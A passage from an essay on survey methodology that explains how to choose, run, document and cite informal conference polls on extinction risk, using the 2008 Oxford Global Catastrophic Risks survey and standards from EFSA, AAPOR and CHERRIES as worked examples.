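The extra effort in these two projects produced exact definitions, known numbers of respondents, recorded reasons and a chance for people to correct misunderstandings. It did not provide a way to check long-range estimates or bring in the experts who stayed away. The projects also showed disagreement instead of a single median, which is less convenient for anyone who wants one number but better describes what informed people believe.

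### A rule for choosing

Anyone considering using a weak figure should first write down the decision it will inform. They should then work out that decision twice, once with the lowest and once with the highest estimate that has a defensible source and describes the same event.

- **Use a range** if the decision is the same at both ends, or if readers need to see how far estimates differ. If the decision changes somewhere in between, state the break-even point as well, and look for evidence about which side of it the truth lies on. A poll should not decide the matter alone.
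- **Use the single figure** to report what a particular group believed, with its size and the date. It can also serve as a labelled placeholder while someone builds a model, provided that they replace it or test other values before acting on the result.
- **Use no figure** if the only available estimate concerns a different event, if all the estimates derive from one poll, or if the number will reach readers without its source and range. A ranking or a description of how the disaster could happen may be enough.

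A government may want to allow for the chance of extinction when it values benefits a century away, as the Stern Review did. The survey's 19% before 2100 is about 0.23% a year, which would reduce the value of such a benefit by about a fifth. The superforecasters' 1% would reduce it by little more than 1%. If a flood barrier is still worth building after its distant benefits are cut by a fifth, it is worth building on either estimate, and the government can publish the range. If it is worth building only on the superforecasters' figure, the government should say so and explain why it trusts that figure more.

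## Running and documenting a poll at a meeting

Someone polling a room can avoid most of the problems of the 2008 survey, and much of the work takes little effort. Pollsters, medical journals, food-safety regulators and climate scientists already have standards for this work. None of them wrote their standards for straw polls about extinction, so a few of the requirements need adapting.

### Before the meeting

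The organiser should first ask whether a poll is needed. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) begins with a review of published evidence. The authority's scientists can skip formal elicitation if they find a known value or an estimate with a measured uncertainty. Astronomers have calculated the chance of a large asteroid impact, for example, so an organiser who wants that figure should look it up.

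The next step is to write down what the poll is for and whom it should describe. In *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys*, which introduced the CHERRIES checklist for reporting online surveys, Eysenbach (2004) remarked that "every biased sample is an unbiased sample of another target population". For a conference poll, that population is just the attendees who chose to answer.

If the purpose requires experts, the organiser has to decide who counts as one before inviting anyone. EFSA writes a profile of the knowledge it needs and sets criteria, such as five years' relevant experience for a food inspector. It also suggests asking the first experts to name "counter-experts" who disagree with them, which would help in a field where people worried about catastrophe tend to meet each other.

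The question must then name an event and a date. EFSA wants a quantity that somebody could in principle observe, in units that respondents normally use. In its worked example, one input to a risk model is the growth rate of a bacterium while food travels from the border to the customer. Inspectors are more used to thinking in levels of contamination, so the question asks what the level would be on arrival if it were 100 units per gram at the border. The scientists divide the answer by 100 to get the rate.

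Human extinction fails the first test, since nobody would be left to observe it. A world population below 5,000, the definition in the 2022 forecasting tournament, passes. An organiser could put it in two ways and hand out the versions at random:

- **Version A:** What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive on 1 January 2100?
- **Version B:** What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that at least 5,000 people will be alive on 1 January 2100?

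The probabilities requested in versions A and B must add up to 100%, so an answer of 97% to version B implies 3% for version A. If the median is 10% in one group and the other group's answers imply a median of 3%, the organiser should publish both. In a small room, chance could also explain such a gap. With 20 people answering each version, the share who put the risk at 10% or more could easily differ by 30 percentage points between the groups even if the wording made no difference. A comparison this small will therefore reveal only large effects of wording, but some effects on extinction estimates are very large.

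Eysenbach also recommends randomising or alternating the order of questions. Someone with 40 respondents should vary either the wording or the order, because varying both would leave ten people in each group.

Three to five people who did not help write the questionnaire should then test it, as EFSA advises for Delphi surveys, and report how long it took and what confused them.

The last job before the meeting is to write up the results with blanks for the numbers: "Of __ people invited, __ answered this question. The median was __%, the middle half of the answers ran from __% to __%, __ people answered zero and __ had no opinion." EFSA similarly has a steering group write the whole protocol before any expert gives a judgement. If the organiser posts this text on the conference website in advance, everyone can see whether the organiser later replaces the median with a more dramatic mean.

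### Collecting the answers

People should answer before the first talk. At the 2026 Harvard event, the average estimate rose by more than six points in about an hour. Organizers can email a link that closes before the opening session and use the mailing list as a sampling frame. Beard and colleagues suggest anonymous remote answers to reduce the influence that people at conferences have on one another, but they doubt that this is enough in a close-knit field, where people may have absorbed their colleagues' views long before the meeting.

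The organiser should keep the text of the invitation, because Eysenbach warns that its wording heavily influences who takes part. "Help us measure the risk of extinction" and "Five-minute survey for participants" will attract different people.

Each question needs a box for a number and three others: "zero, I think this is impossible", "no opinion" and "I would rather not say". Eysenbach recommends giving every question a non-response option and requiring people to choose an option. Nobody can then leave a blank that might mean zero, as some respondents may have done in 2008. People can still decline any question, which is their right under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Zero needs its own box because a range can hide it. The lowest option at the Harvard event was "Under 5%", so someone who thought the outcome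 impossible ticked the same box as someone who put it at 4%.

Organizers can also use the form to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, with a reason for each. EFSA's sample questionnaire uses this order. In its invented results, one expert's entire reason for a median is "I guess." EFSA recommends asking such experts for a fuller explanation in the next round. A straw poll may have no next round, but publishing "I guess" with the number still lets readers see that the expert gave no further basis for it.

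A meeting with a free afternoon can collect a second set of answers after a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe one way to do this in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"). Participants defend their estimates openly, then submit final ones anonymously, and nobody presses them to agree. This suits a meeting better than a Delphi study, in which people exchange anonymous summaries and for which EFSA allows five to ten weeks per round. With either method, the organiser should decide beforehand which set of answers will provide the headline estimate, because discussion can push groups towards the most extreme views expressed, as Beard and colleagues point out.

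Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. Suppose three people put a risk at 1%, 5% and 40%. Their mean is 15.3%. If their test results earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted mean is

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.1%.

Multiple studies have found that such weighting improves predictions, but Beard and colleagues consider it poorly suited to existential risk because no test question resembles an unprecedented catastrophe. The tournament's results support their view, since accuracy on short-range questions had no significant correlation with views on long-run risk. Organizers might still find it worthwhile to include a few test questions at a meeting and publish the scores beside the unweighted results, to show how well the respondents estimate ordinary quantities.

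### Publishing the results

AAPOR requires some details as soon as the results appear and others within 30 days of a request. For a short poll, it is easier to publish everything at once.

| What to publish | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire as people saw it | AAPOR: exact wording and presentation, plus any earlier information likely to influence answers |
| Organiser, funder, dates, method and any payment | AAPOR: all of these, including a statement if there was no payment |
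| How people heard about the poll | Eysenbach: ideally the announcement itself, as an appendix |
| Counts at every stage | AAPOR: enough detail to calculate a participation rate |
| Respondents' fields | EFSA: the expert panel and how the organisers selected it |
| Every answer, without names | AAPOR: access to de-identified data on request, within a year |
| Reasons for the answers | EFSA: an anonymised version |
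| Limitations | AAPOR: a general statement |

AAPOR does not count AI-generated answers as coming from participants, so an organiser who sends out a link to a poll should ask people to answer it themselves.

Reporting counts is safer than reporting rates, because rates have several definitions. Suppose an organiser invites 60 people, 45 open the form, 36 agree to take part and 30 finish. Eysenbach's participation rate is 36/45, or 80%, and the completion rate is 30/36, or 83%. Both are correct, but only half of those invited finished. Even the checklist's introduction inverts the traditional response rate, defining it as the number of people who received a questionnaire divided by the number who completed it.

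The report should give the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the number of respondents who answered zero, but no margin of error. AAPOR allows a measure of precision for a volunteer sample only if the pollster explains and validates the statistical model behind it. Otherwise the report must state that the sample was not random and how this may affect the conclusions. For a meeting, the statement could read: "Respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, so we give no margin of error. The result may not describe other attendees or other researchers."

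The poll report should include a separate line on how far to trust the figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates likelihood from confidence. "Likely" refers to an outcome's probability, while the confidence scale rates the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the panel's language. Organizers of a straw poll could report a median of 10% and add, "We have very low confidence in this as an estimate of the risk, because respondents cited little evidence and disagreed widely."

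This differs from asking respondents how sure they feel. The Harvard audience felt surer after one talk, although the available evidence about AI had not changed in that hour. The IPCC's scales are also hard to use. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how the panel's authors apply the scales, reports that their meaning is still debated. An organiser should therefore explain the confidence rating in ordinary words.

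### A record for the 2008 survey

Most of these details fit on one page. This is the record for the 2008 survey, using only what Sandberg and Bostrom published in their report, except in the last row:

| Item | 2008 survey |
|---|---|
| Source | *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, technical report 2008-1, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Purpose | Not reported |
| Funder | Not reported |
| Population | "Participants" at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference |
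| Place and date | Oxford, 17–20 July 2008; day of the answers not reported |
| Paper or online; named or anonymous | Not reported |
| Invitation and payment | Not reported |
| Question | Best guess at the chance of different disasters before 2100; exact wording and order not reported |
| Definition of extinction | Not reported |
| Options for zero and no opinion | Not reported |
| Number of people present | Not reported |
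| Number who received the form | Not reported |
| Number who returned it | Not reported |
| Number who answered the overall question | Not reported |
| Respondents' fields | Not reported |
| Median, extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| Spread | Individual answers plotted as dots; values not reported |
| Blanks | Left out, although some may have meant zero |
| Confidence in the result | No rating; "grain of salt", with a warning about cognitive biases |
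| Added from other sources | Reportedly 13 respondents (disputed); "mainly academic experts", according to Bostrom in 2012 |

The last row separates later information from the original report, so that an uncertain count of 13 does not come to be treated as part of it. Sandberg and Bostrom could still fill in several gaps if the completed forms survive.

### Citing the poll

The cover of the 2008 report has a "Cite as" line with the authors, title and report number. It helps readers find the document but doesn't tell them how to describe the result. A sentence for that purpose would be:

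In an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, an unreported number of participants gave their best guess at the chance of human extinction before 2100. The median was 19%, excluding blank answers.

A newspaper could use a shorter version: "At least half of those who answered an informal poll at a 2008 conference on catastrophes put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19% or higher." This makes clear that the 19% is an opinion and avoids the word "median".

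AAPOR requires its members to describe other people's research accurately, including its methods and how far it is comparable with their own. For conference polls, that comes down to four habits:

1. **Open the original.** Check the event, the deadline and the type of average. If the original is unavailable, name the document that supplied the number.
2. **Keep the count and the caveat with the figure.** This applies to later mentions too, where "the 2008 conference poll" takes up hardly more room than "a 2008 survey".
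3. **Give the year in which people answered.** A paper from 2026 that takes the 19% from an article published in 2022 is still quoting opinions from 2008.
4. **Write "participants" unless the source shows that they were experts on the question.** Bostrom's later description gives some grounds for "academics". It gives none for calling a lawyer or an astronomer an expert on pandemics.

Writers should also avoid crediting the 2008 report's figure to the institute, as in "the Future of Humanity Institute estimates." The institute did not adopt the figure, and the report's cover states that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's. The authors were themselves reporting other people's guesses.

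### Corrections and review dates

Editors can ask for the record before publication. One journal template based on AAPOR's rules requires an appendix of disclosure details for every data source, which the journal typesets and publishes with the article. Editors could extend this requirement to polls that authors only cite, at least when a calculation depends on one. A biosecurity paper that uses the 2008 medians would then include a short version of the table above.

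Corrections should be visible where people read the figure. The published version of Eysenbach's checklist has a note on its first page that identifies it as a corrected version and links to the correction statement. A note for an article that misdescribed the 2008 survey could be just as short: "An earlier version attributed this figure to experts. The source describes the respondents only as conference participants and does not give their number."

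AAPOR expects pollsters to try to send a correction to everyone who received a factual distortion of their data. If the distortion was public, they must also correct it in a public forum as similar as possible to the one where they first released the data. Someone who published a poll on a website and finds it misreported in a newspaper should post a correction on the website and write to the newspaper, whose readers may never see the website. The duty covers factual errors, such as calling the 19% a probability of existential catastrophe, but not differences of interpretation, such as whether the figure is good enough to use in a budget.

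Encyclopedia editors could give the figure once in an article, with the number of respondents, the date and the caveat, and link to that passage from other sections. They could also set a date, perhaps five years after the poll, for checking whether a better source exists. AAPOR's code doesn't require a review date, but old opinions about a fast-moving technology need review more than most survey results do. An author can print the review date in the original report and deposit the data in a public archive, which may outlast the institute that ran the poll.

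### What the paperwork costs

The full standards would be too demanding for most conference organisers. EFSA's guidance runs to 278 pages. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, which compares survey guidelines in medicine, counts 30 items in CHERRIES and 35 in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a checklist for Delphi and other consensus methods. Hemming and colleagues suggest that financial and practical difficulties help explain why elicitation in conservation remains largely informal. EFSA also teaches a lighter, semi-formal method alongside the three full ones (Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

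A straw poll needs far less. Publishing the form and counting the people in the room each take minutes. An organiser who can do nothing else should do both, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the form or the headcount years later.

Privacy is a harder problem, because people at a small meeting know each other. Suppose 30 people attend and only one is a volcanologist. If the organiser publishes a row that reads "volcanology, 60%", everyone can work out what that person answered. The organiser can instead publish the number of people in each field in a separate table, merging any group smaller than about five. Each person's answers should stay together in one row, so that readers can check whether they are consistent. With fields listed separately, though, readers can't see whether AI researchers gave different answers about AI from everyone else.

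Written reasons can also identify people. AAPOR now tells pollsters to consider what readily available AI tools could reveal, and such a tool might match a distinctive paragraph to its author's published work. The organiser can paraphrase the reasons or ask permission to print them. In their 2026 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues listed participants who agreed to be named but kept the responses anonymous. That is reasonable with 272 people, but with only 13, readers may try to guess which of the named participants answered 90%.

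The other danger is that a well-documented straw poll will look like a rigorous study. A review of surveys of pharmacists, *Pharmacists’ Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice of Medication Therapy Management*, labelled studies "high quality" if they met at least 75% of the relevant items on CROSS, another checklist for reporting surveys. The reviewers noted that a missing item does not make a study poor. Nor does a complete report make a study good, since a poll of 13 friends could report every item and score 100%. *Job Satisfaction Among Healthcare Professionals During and Directly After the COVID-19 Pandemic* handles this better. It uses CROSS only to judge how completely studies were reported, and a separate tool to judge their quality. AAPOR likewise forbids members to cite their adherence to its code as evidence of competence.

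The simplest safeguard is a title that identifies the source as a conference poll. CROSS, as reproduced in *Educational approaches to the relationship between cervical adjusting and risk*, calls for the word "survey" in the title or abstract. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* meets that requirement but doesn't mention a conference. If the title had been *A Straw Poll at the 2008 Oxford Conference on Global Catastrophic Risks*, every accurate reference list would have included the most important caveat.

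It is uncertain whether any of this would change how people cite polls, and neither AAPOR's code nor Eysenbach's article offers evidence. *Quality of reporting web-based and non-web-based survey studies* examined 200 articles published between 2004 and 2016 and found widespread gaps, including in how they described their questionnaires, samples and response rates, so a checklist does not guarantee good reporting, let alone good citing. At least two later publications garbled the 2008 report's title even though its cover has a "Cite as" line. A journal could test whether a recommended citation sentence helps by printing one under a random half of its survey articles and checking whether later writers give the year and the number of respondents more often for those articles.
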